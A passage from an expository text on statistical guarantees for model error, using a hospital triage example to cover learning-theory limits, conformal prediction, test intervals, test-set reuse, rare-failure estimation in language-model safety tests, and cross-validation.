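Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for networks flexible enough to memorise their data, no formula based on the training records and the trained model gives a close estimate of the true error for every training procedure and every distribution.

A version of the argument applies to the clinic. Suppose its 22.5 million desk entries are equally likely and a coin toss decided the correct answer for each. One procedure ignores the records and always returns the same classifier, which by luck has every answer right. Another memorises the 4,000 training records and tosses a coin for every other entry, so it is wrong about half the time. Both classifiers match the records and look random elsewhere, so a formula that uses only the records and the trained model must give both the same error bound. To be valid for the memorising procedure,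 that bound has to be about 50%, which is 50 points too high for the first procedure.

A formula may also take the training procedure into account. Gastpar and colleagues found that this helps, but that no such formula is tight under all distributions for a procedure that is flexible and learns well under some of them. This is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose bound is fairly tight for their compressed students but would be vacuous for most other networks.

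The argument does not apply to records kept out of training. On 1,000 such records, the lucky classifier would make no errors and the memorised one would make about 500.

### Learning rates for one distribution at a time

Uniform bounds are pessimistic partly because the worst distribution can be different for each number of records. *A Theory of Universal Learning*, published by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues in 2021, instead keeps the distribution fixed as the number of records grows.

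Suppose the hospital wants to learn a rule of the form "urgent if the heart rate is at least t", where t can be any whole number and the physicians follow such a rule. Let the true threshold be 120, with 1% of patients at exactly 119 and 1% at exactly 120. Once the records include both values, only the right threshold fits. The chance that 1,000 records lack at least one of them is at most 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 11,000, and this chance falls exponentially as records are added. An opponent who knows that the hospital has 1,000 records can choose a harder population, in which one patient in 1,000 has a heart rate whose label can't be inferred from the other records. About 37% of training sets then miss that heart rate, and the procedure has to guess its label. The opponent can do the same for any number of records n, so the worst-case error falls only in proportion to 1/n.

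Bousquet and colleagues proved that, when some candidate can be perfect, every nontrivial list of candidates falls into one of three groups. The best procedure's error falls exponentially for every distribution, falls in proportion to 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. These rates describe the typical effect of adding data better than a uniform bound does, but, as with pointwise consistency, nobody can say in advance how many records are enough. The 1-in-11,000 figure depends on the two 1% shares, so a hospital that doesn't know those shares cannot calculate it.

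### What unlabelled data can certify

In that example, the hospital could estimate the shares from recorded heart rates, without any physician's verdict. The clerk makes a desk entry for every patient, while each verdict takes a physician's time. In *Relatively Smart*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) study how far such unlabelled data can go towards establishing a guarantee for the distribution at hand. They assume that some classifier on the list is always right.

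Earlier researchers had hoped for a "smart" procedure, one that does about as well on every distribution of inputs as a procedure designed by someone who knew that distribution. This is impossible in general. For some lists, there is a family of distributions where a procedure designed for any one distribution learns quickly on it, but any single procedure does little better than guessing on at least one distribution in the family. Dughmi and Pour trace the failure to distributions that look the same in unlabelled data but require different procedures.

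Suppose there are a million possible desk entries, and the correct answer is the same for all but 10,000 of them. Nobody knows which entries are the exceptions or what the common answer is. If patients are spread evenly over the million entries, a program that gives everyone the most frequent answer in its training records will be wrong for about 1% of patients. If half of the patients come from the 10,000 exceptions, it will be wrong for about 50%.

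The two populations differ in how often the same desk entry comes up twice. Among 1,000 unlabelled records, the hospital should expect about 0.5 matching pairs in the even population and about 12.6 in the other, so it can tell them apart. With 100 records, it would find no match in 88% of samples even from the second population. A *certifier* is a formula that estimates a program's error from unlabelled records. Dughmi and Pour require that it never underestimate that error on average, whichever distribution is real. So if 100 records contain no match, an acceptable certifier here must report about 43% or more on average. The program's error rate may well be 1%, but the hospital can't show this from those records.

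The researchers therefore ask a single procedure to compete only with error rates that someone could certify. They call such a procedure *relatively smart* and prove that one exists. If a specially designed procedure has a certifiable error rate of c with m records, theirs has an error rate of at most

2.72 × c + η, using about 2.72 × m²/η labelled records,

for any η between 0 and 1. Suppose a specialist could certify 2% with 100 records. With η at 5%, the general procedure is sure to reach about 10.4%, but it needs some 544,000 records to do so. The constants may be improvable. The squaring of m essentially isn't, because for some lists no procedure can manage with substantially fewer labelled records.

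In a sequel, *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) show that ordinary empirical risk minimisation is relatively smart too, again with a squared number of records. They also show that the extra records can all be unlabelled, which would suit a hospital with plenty of desk entries and few verdicts. However, their procedure for this is impractical to compute, and they prove that no efficient procedure can do it in general if it can use the list only by asking which candidate best fits chosen data. These results also assume that some classifier is always right, which is false at the clinic because its physicians sometimes reach different verdicts on identical desk entries.

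### Prediction sets

A program that may give more than one answer can have a low error rate for every distribution. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, produces a set of answers for each patient and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one.

Suppose the hospital has a program that estimates each patient's probability of being urgent. To get sets that are right at least 95% of the time, it can proceed as follows:

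1. Give each possible answer a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the program assigns to it. Implausible answers get high scores.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the 1,000 held-out patients, and find the 951st lowest. Call it t.
3. For a new patient, report every answer whose score is at most t.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the held-out ones, the score of the correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, ignoring ties. The chance that it is one of the 951 lowest is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. This argument doesn't depend on P or on the quality of the program, although a poor program reports "urgent or not urgent" more often.

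The 95% is an average over patients, so a program that reported "not urgent" for everyone at the clinic would meet it, just as it would meet the hospital's limit on the error rate. The hospital can fix this by finding a separate threshold for urgent patients. With about 50 of them in the held-out set, the threshold would be the 49th lowest of their scores.

Coverage of 95% for each desk entry would be better still, because every patient could then rely on the figure. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showed that no useful procedure can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs are so detailed that hardly any entry occurs twice. If somebody reversed the correct answers for one such entry and its closest neighbours, the hospital's records would almost certainly look the same. Since either answer could be right, the procedure must include "urgent" at least 95% of the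 time and "not urgent" at least 95% of the time. It therefore has to report both at least 90% of the time, even for a patient who is obviously well. A program that ignores the desk entry, reports both answers to a random 95% of patients and gives the rest an empty set would meet the requirement.

In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a compromise that requires 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. One way to achieve this is to raise the average coverage to 99.5%, because sets that fail for only 0.5% of all patients can't fail for more than 5% of a group that large. The researchers proved that if the groups can be chosen in any way, no procedure can do meaningfully better than this for every distribution. The hospital can do better by naming a few groups in advance, such as patients over 70, and finding a separate threshold for each. It needs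 at least 19 held-out records per group. With fewer, it would have to report both answers for everyone in the group to get a 95% guarantee that relies only on ranks.

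## Estimating the error of a trained model on the distribution sampled

The bounds in the last section are loose for most large models because they have to cover every classifier that training might have produced. After training, the hospital has a single classifier, f, and can estimate its error rate by counting its errors on new cases. The 3.4% error rate that the running example has so far treated as exact is such an estimate, based on 34 errors on 1,000 held-out patients, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 4.7%.

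### Sixty errors in 2,000 cases

A larger test would narrow the interval. The hospital can run one as follows:

1. Fix the model, including details such as the software version and the probability above which it marks a patient urgent. Changing any of these later makes it a different model.
2. Draw cases at random from the population that the claim is about, and have physicians reach a verdict on each.
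3. Run the model on every case and count the errors.
4. Report the number of errors, the number of cases and an interval for the error rate.

The population in step 2 is easy to leave vague. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Don't Hold Out On Me* that any evaluation of predictions should specify where it will take place, because accuracy tends to fall as new cases become less like the training data.

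Suppose the hospital draws 2,000 recent clinic patients who played no part in building f, and f errs on 60 of them, or 3%. The 95% *exact binomial interval* for f's true error rate is 2.3% to 3.8%, entirely below the hospital's limit of 5%. The interval excludes lower rates because f would then have less than a 2.5% chance of making 60 or more errors, and higher rates because f would then have less than a 2.5% chance of making 60 or fewer.

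Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.030,

or 3 points either way, so its interval runs from 0% to 6%. It is wider mainly because it allows for the amount of random variation that occurs at an error rate of 50%. Error counts vary much less when errors are rare, and the exact calculation takes this into account. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for other losses, such as one that counts a missed patient ten times as heavily as a false alarm, because the binomial formula covers only counts. With either method, the hospital needs about four times as many cases to halve the width.

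The interval for the overall error rate can be narrow even when the interval for the errors that matter most is wide. If 100 of the 2,000 patients were urgent and f missed 30 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate is 21% to 40%.

### What the 95% refers to

The model f gets each randomly drawn patient wrong with probability R(f, P), so the probability of any given number of errors in 2,000 independent cases depends on P only through R(f, P). If f had a 3% error rate at both a children's hospital and a clinic for retired miners, the error counts from tests at the two places would have the same distribution. A statistician can therefore prove that the interval works for every P by checking every error rate from 0% to 100%.

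The interval from 2.3% to 3.8% applies only to the clinic, because the patients came from there. The same method would probably have given an interval around 16% if the hospital had sampled patients from the emergency department.

Before the hospital draws its sample, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains f's true error rate. Grote and colleagues stress that this kind of guarantee "holds only before we sample". After sampling, the interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. If 1,000 hospitals each ran such a test, at most about 50 would report an interval that missed the true rate, and those hospitals would not know that theirs had missed.

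Fisher's and Neyman's arguments in the last section give the hospital reasons to rely on its interval anyway. If it instead uses a prior under which all error rates are equally likely, the range with a 95% probability of containing f's error rate is also 2.3% to 3.8%, so the distinction changes the numbers little with this much data.

### When the interval is wrong

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test cases to build or choose f, that the cases are independent, and that the physicians' verdicts are correct. The table shows how the interval for 60 errors in 2,000 cases changes when one of these assumptions fails.

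| What the hospital finds out | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 2.3% to 3.8% |
| f was the best of 1,000 models tried on these cases | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| f had memorised 300 of the cases in training | 2.7% to 4.5% |
| The cases came in groups of ten similar ones | about 2.0% to 4.2% |
| Up to 2% of the verdicts are wrong | 0.3% to 5.8% |

The second row deals with selection. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain that choosing the candidate with the best score favours candidates that were lucky on that sample. Suppose the hospital tries 1,000 models on its 2,000 cases, every model has a true error rate of 5.5%, and the models' errors are unrelated. The luckiest model will make about 78 errors, an observed error rate of 3.9% with an ordinary interval of 3.1% to 4.8%. The hospital would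 conclude that this model meets the 5% limit, although none of the 1,000 does.

To correct for this, the hospital can divide the permitted 5% chance of a wrong interval among the 1,000 models, which leaves 0.005% for each. This is the same reasoning as for uniform bounds. The interval for the luckiest model becomes 2.4% to 6.0%, which includes the true rate.

Farzaneh and Simeone treat selection as a series of hypothesis tests. A model passes only if a model with an error rate above the limit would be very unlikely to make so few errors. With 2,000 cases and a 5% limit, a single model fixed in advance passes with up to 83 errors. With 1,000 models, each passes with up to 63 errors, which keeps the chance that any unacceptable model passes to at most 5%. With 60 errors, f passes under either rule.

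The correction works only if all 1,000 models existed before anybody saw a test score. Developers more often look at a score, change the model and test again. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the later models then depend on the test data. Even if a developer learned only "better" or "worse" after each of 20 tests, the answers could have led to about a million different models, and a correction would have to cover them all.

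Grote and colleagues therefore say that a test set can be used only once. Each new test set leaves fewer cases for training. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), recommends keeping several test sets and, after testing on one, using it only to choose between models.

*Leakage* means that information from the test reaches the model in a way that won't happen in use. Some patients visit the clinic repeatedly, so a random split of the records can put the same person in both the training set and the test set. If f gets 300 of the 2,000 cases right only because it has memorised them, its 60 errors come from the other 1,700, a rate of 3.5%. The hospital can correct for this if it can identify the 300. The problem is worse if the clerk sometimes adds "moved to resuscitation" to a desk entry later. The note gives f the answer in the test but is absent when a new patient arrives, so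 the hospital learns almost nothing from the test about how f performs at the desk.

Grouped cases, such as the patients from one bus crash, carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard adjustment, which divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 2,000 cases carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The table widens the interval by √1.9 on each side, which is an approximation. Kaur recommends that testers also report an interval from a statistical model of the grouping.

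Wrong verdicts can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose 2% of the verdicts are wrong and the measured error rate is 3%. If f gets all of those patients right, its correct answers are counted as errors, and its true error rate is 1%. If f has learned the physicians' mistakes, for example by underrating chest pain in women as they do, and agrees with all the wrong verdicts, its true error rate is 5%. Labelling more cases in the same way would not remove the bias. The hospital could ask a second group of physicians to review a random part of the sample, which would at least show how often verdicts differ.

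### Evidence on the reuse of test sets

In principle, repeated testing on the same cases could make scores badly misleading. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for this effect in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests in the common task framework. Kaggle divides each competition's test cases into public and private parts. Competitors see their public scores throughout but their private scores only at the end. If they had adapted their models to the public cases, their private scores should be noticeably worse than their public ones.

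Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Gaps were more common among the top tenth of submissions, but they were typically less than one percentage point. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger average gaps, but these had other problems. One did not split its public and private cases properly at random, and the other four had effectively very small test sets, including one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 cases as a reasonable protection against this kind of overfitting, five times as many as the hospital has.

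The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the result surprised many researchers and that the ranking of models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also held up on newly collected pictures.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against using the test set to choose a model's settings. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and picked the best by its score on either a separate validation set or the test set. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a standard set of small photographs and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task.

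When every model was tuned on the test set, the best model stayed the same on all five tasks, and only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. But 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking when they were tuned this way and their rivals were not. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm if everyone does it and admits it.

That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but the hospital needs an error rate. If f's true error rate were 5.8%, understating it by 2.8 points would make it look like 3%. The experiment also used random search, which doesn't use earlier scores to choose new settings, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptive methods could produce larger gaps. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related problem, in which further tuning on validation data leads to settings that do worse on new cases. This happened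 in about 40% of the tuning runs.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Developers of language models often publish test scores without any interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger "super-population" of possible questions. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

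√(s(1 − s)/n),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. HumanEval, a test of programming ability, has 164 problems. For a model that solves 84% of them, the interval is about 78% to 90%.

The super-population is assumed for convenience; nobody drew the 164 problems at random from a larger collection. The interval indicates how much the score might change with other problems of the same kind. It doesn't measure how often the model writes correct code for its users.

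Miller also gives advice on grouped questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model was three times what the simple formula gave. Miller suggests publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. Suppose f makes 60 errors on the hospital's 2,000 cases and a rival makes 44. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval of −0.2 to 1.8 percentage points for the rival's advantage, so the two models might be equally good. But if both models are wrong about 34 of the same patients, then only f is wrong about another 26 and only the rival about another 10. The paired interval is 0.2 to 1.4 points,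 so the rival is probably better.

Language models also differ from f in that they can give different answers to the same question. The uncertainty in a score therefore comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty from randomness. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to steady the scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

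Relying on a single response per prompt is a particular concern in safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) classified prompts by a model's most common response over 20 attempts and found that a single attempt gave the wrong classification for about 7.5% of them. It recommends at least three attempts per prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once in its most predictable mode. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

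*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that tests with few answers per prompt systematically underestimate the risk in operation. However, one random answer to each of many randomly drawn prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate per answer. Such a test provides very little information about any single prompt, or about the chance that someone who keeps asking will eventually get a harmful answer. If a request has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a harmful answer, one attempt will almost certainly get a safe answer, but 10,000 attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

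Safety reports do not always make clear which rate they give. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which lists 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers to each prompt. The interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. In nine such reports, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

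### No failures in n trials

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so a clean test supports a 95% upper limit of

p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

The 3 in the rule is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that refuses them all may still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

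A test with no failures is also poor evidence of improvement. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a harm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts would be 77% as likely to produce no failures under the old rate as under the new one, so passing it barely supports the claim. Kaur also warns against overcounting trials. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, the whole sequence counts as a single trial.

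Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object to reporting a failure rate of zero when a test finds no failures, since "zero is not a rate". They cite a study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one in 930.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure. Fixing the failure creates a new system, so the count starts again unless the developer can show that the fix did no harm elsewhere.

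Fatal crashes are so rare that it is hard to prove the safety of vehicles by driving them. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show from mileage alone that a self-driving system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive it about 300 million miles without one. That would take a fleet of 3,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, two years, and the software would have to stay essentially the same throughout. Nonfatal injury crashes are much more common, so the company could put an upper bound on their rate far sooner.

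In practice, testing alone cannot show that aircraft software is reliable enough. Engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and supporting that claim would take three billion hours of testing without one. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. The claim therefore needs other evidence, such as proofs about the code or backup systems that fail independently.

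### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Chatbots receive so many queries that even very rare failures occur. Angell and colleagues point out that a system answering a million queries a day will have a one-in-a-million failure about once a day. Since 2025, researchers have developed methods that use extra assumptions to estimate such rates from far fewer trials than direct counting needs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with the probability that each test query will produce a bad answer. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, then extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

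Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern. That pattern can break if, for example, one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always causes a failure. A set of 900 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase, in which case it can't be detected from the set's ten highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets up to 1,000 times as large as the originals, but a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many queries as a typical test contains.

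Angell and colleagues estimate the failure rate for one query at a time. They sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reduce the weight of each failure in proportion to how much more likely the alteration made it. If every harmful answer is 200 times as likely in the altered version, ten failures in 500 samples count as 0.05 of a failure, a rate of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size with 500 samples. The method is unbiased in theory, but a small sample can miss failures that the original model produces but the altered version rarely does.

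In one programming task that Reichherzer and colleagues studied, the altered model never produced the kinds of failure that the original did, and the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true failure rate. Their own method measures failures in an altered model and extrapolates back to the original, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. For the same task, its estimate was 1.3 times the true rate.

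Of 41 estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The estimates used about 1,000 labelled answers for error rates down to around one in 100,000, whereas a direct test of the same size that found no errors would support an upper limit of only 0.3%. But one estimate was about an eighth of the true rate, and all the tests involved versions of one fairly small model writing short pieces of code. The method also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers often lack.

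Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, it may be possible to define six stages, each with a one in ten chance of leading to the next. By the formula in *SCARCE* (2026), direct sampling would need about 100 million trials for a good estimate, while a staged method with 1,000 trials per stage needs about 6,000. The staged method needs a score for how close an answer is to failure. *SCARCE* uses a score learned from data, because people can seldom write down a good one for language.

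*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such an estimate can hide a real failure if it is too low, and can cause false alarms or waste auditors' time if it is too high. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the riskiest query were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

All these estimates also depend on the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of answers that use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied widely between sets of prompts. A developer who publishes a rate of one in 100,000 therefore has to say which prompts it covers.

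## Estimating the error of a training procedure

Testing a trained model f on new cases gives an interval for that model's error rate. A vendor who plans to retrain at fifty hospitals needs the error rate of the training procedure, which is the average error rate of the models it produces from training samples of a given size.

A claim about a training procedure's average error can be true when the same claim about a particular model it produced is false, and vice versa. Suppose 19 out of 20 training samples lead to a perfect model and the twentieth leads to one that is wrong for 60% of patients. The procedure's average error is 3%, but each hospital gets a model with an error rate of either 0% or 60%.

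Like the hospital, a regulator who approves one fixed product needs the first claim, about a single trained model. A company that retrains every month needs the second claim, about the training procedure, when it plans ahead, because next year's models don't exist yet. A researcher who proposes a new method also needs the second claim. Luo and Barber (2024) point out in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that papers often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, a paper may state that logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, performs well on some problem, and support this with the held-out score of a single trained model.

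### K-fold cross-validation

To estimate the procedure's error, the hospital can use all 5,000 of its old records for both training and testing. With K = 5, cross-validation works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into five *folds* of 1,000.
2. Set the first fold aside, train a model on the other 4,000 records, and count its errors on the first fold.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, which gives five models in all.
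4. Add up the errors and divide by 5,000.

Suppose the first model is f, which makes 34 errors, and the other four make 41, 52, 38 and 45. The total is 210, so the cross-validation score is 4.2%. Each record is used as a test case once, for a model that did not train on it.

Developers commonly then train a sixth model on all 5,000 records and use that one, but the first five models made all 210 errors. The error estimate is also based on training with 4,000 records, so it is usually a little too high for a model trained on 5,000. Using more folds shrinks this difference but requires more training runs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025) argue in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* that the size of the split should depend on the data and the model instead of convention.

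### What the score estimates

The 4.2% is not necessarily an estimate of the sixth model's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, study least squares when the true relationship is linear with normal errors. They prove that, for given inputs, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the trained model's true error. The score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted line, while the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and in this setting the two are independent.

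Suppose two hospitals each trained a model on patients with identical inputs whose outcomes differed only by chance. If the hospitals swapped cross-validation scores, each would know as much about its own model as before. A low score is therefore no sign that a hospital's model is better than average for the training procedure. Bates and colleagues conclude that the score is better understood as an estimate of the procedure's average error.

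The proof covers only least squares. In the paper's simulations with logistic regression, the score tracked the trained model's error, but only weakly, and was still slightly closer to the average error. The difference between the two errors also shrinks when there are many records for each input variable, because all the trained models then have nearly the same error.

An ordinary split into training and test sets has the same limitation if the hospital then trains a new model on all 5,000 records and installs it. The 34 errors in 1,000 are direct evidence about f but only indirect evidence about the new model.

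### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

If the hospital treats the 210 errors as the result of 5,000 independent trials, it gets a 95% interval of 3.6% to 4.8%, which is below its 5% limit. But the trials are not independent. The 1,000 results in a fold all come from the same model, and the five models share most of their training records. If ρ is the average correlation between the results for two patients, the variance of the score is

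1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what the simple formula gives. With 5,000 records, a correlation of only 0.0005 makes the variance 3.5 times as large. The interval becomes 3.2% to 5.2%, and the hospital can no longer say that the procedure meets the limit.

Bates and colleagues simulated a hard case with 90 records and 1,000 input variables, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. Even in a plain linear model with ten records per variable, the intervals missed about 50% more often than they should have.

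The hospital can't solve this by estimating the variance from its five folds. In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the score's variance based on a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased under every distribution. A run in which all five models happen to be worse than usual can look like a normal run of a worse procedure. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that split the data repeatedly or make assumptions.

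*Nested cross-validation*, which Bates and colleagues propose, takes the first route:

1. Divide the records into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds, which gives a predicted error rate.
3. Train a model on all of the remaining folds and measure its error rate on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two rates, and subtract the amount that chance in the fold set aside would contribute by itself.
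5. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions, and average the results.

Suppose that in one round the predicted rate is 4.4% and the measured rate is 3.4%. The squared difference is 1, in squared percentage points. Chance variation in a fold of 1,000 contributes about 0.33, and subtracting it leaves 0.67. The result from a single round is unreliable and can be negative, so it is averaged over all rounds. If the average were 0.3, the score's typical error would be √0.3, or about 0.55 percentage points, and a 95% interval would extend about 1.1 points either way.

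In a simulation much like the first one, nested cross-validation cut the share of intervals that missed the trained model's error from 28% to 13%, against a target of 10%. It did less well on samples of 50 from a real data set on crime in American communities, where the share fell from 24% to 14% even though the intervals were almost three times as wide. Bates and colleagues used about 1,000 times as many training runs as ordinary cross-validation needs. This took ten seconds in their simulated example, but on one machine, a developer whose training run takes a day would need ten days for ordinary cross-validation with ten folds and about 27 years for the nested version.

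### Guarantees for large samples

The other route is to make assumptions. Lin, who defends achievabilism, the view that we should aim for the highest standard a problem allows, counts recent theorems about cross-validation as progress towards a high standard. They show that the K-fold score is pointwise consistent for a broad range of models and converges at the √n rate, so four times as much data halves its typical error. The theorems differ in their assumptions and in which quantity the score estimates.

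Lin takes the list of models from Li (2023), in *Asymptotics of K-Fold Cross Validation*. Li's target is the procedure's average error, and the theorem has three main conditions:

- The records are independent draws from one distribution, and K stays fixed as their number grows.
- The loss is a smooth function of the prediction, as squared error is.
- The trained model's predictions settle towards some limit, not necessarily the right one, and each training record has a small and roughly additive effect on them.

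Least squares, ridge regression and many other standard methods meet the third condition, and so do neural networks with one hidden layer and some random forests. The lasso, a popular method that sets many coefficients to zero, generally doesn't. In Li's simulations with 2,000 records, the 95% intervals contained the average error about 94–96% of the time. The theorem does not cover the hospital's error rate, because the 0/1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, but it could cover the squared error of a program that outputs probabilities.

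Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, do allow 0/1 loss. They assume a form of *stability*, which roughly means that replacing one training record hardly changes the trained model's losses, apart from any change in their overall average. Under this assumption, the simple interval of 3.6% to 4.8% is valid in large samples for the average true error rate of the five models that the hospital trained, but not for the error of the sixth model or the average error over all possible training samples. The five-model average is the right quantity if the hospital sends each patient to one of the five models at random.

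In tests on particle physics and flight delay data, with samples of 700 to 11,000, these intervals covered their target close to 95% of the time. Stability mattered more in comparisons of two methods. When Bayle and colleagues made a neural network and a random forest less stable, their test identified the wrong method as better more than the permitted 5% of the time.

In 2020, Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou proved a result for the average over all training samples, which is what the vendor wants, but they needed stricter stability conditions. All of these results concern the limit as data accumulate. As with other pointwise guarantees, the vendor can't learn from them how many records are enough.

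### What nobody can test without assumptions

Luo and Barber ask how much the vendor could establish without any such conditions. They consider *black-box tests*, which may run the procedure any finite number of times, on real or invented data, and examine the resulting models, but may not read the procedure's code. They require that, for every procedure and every distribution, the test has a probability of at most α of passing the procedure if its average error is at or above the limit τ.

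Let R be the procedure's true average error with n training records, and let N be the number of records available. For a loss between 0 and 1, and a population in which the worst possible classifier is always wrong, the chance that the test passes a good procedure is at most about

α × (1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n).

With n = 4,000, N = 5,000 and both τ and α at 5%, a procedure that never makes an error has at most a 5.3% chance of passing, only slightly more than if the test ignored the data and passed 5% of procedures at random.

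To see why, suppose a second procedure behaves like the perfect one unless its training data include a certain typing mistake, when it returns a model that is wrong about everybody. Suppose also that one record in 78,000 contains the mistake. About 5% of training samples of 4,000 then include it, so the procedure's average error is about 5% and the test must almost always reject it. But there is a 94% chance that none of the hospital's 5,000 records contains the mistake, and the test then can't distinguish the two procedures. A test that often passed the perfect procedure would therefore often pass the bad one too.

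The theorem assumes infinitely many possible inputs or outcomes, so that a tester cannot find the mistake by trying every possibility. The clinic's 22.5 million desk entries are finite, but nobody could try every training set made from them.

More data would help, but the hospital would need a great deal of it. Luo and Barber show that a simple test comes close to the best possible. The test splits the records into separate batches, trains a model on all but one record of each batch, and tests the model on the remaining record. Even if none of the models makes an error, the procedure needs 59 batches, or about 236,000 records, to pass at a 5% limit. If the procedure's average error were 4.2%, any black-box test would need at least about 1.3 million records to have an 80% chance of passing it. For f alone, 2,000 new cases were enough to put the whole interval below 5%.

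The same limits apply to a comparison of two procedures. If the loss has no upper bound, as with the squared error of a predicted waiting time, the chance of passing stays at or below α however much data there is.

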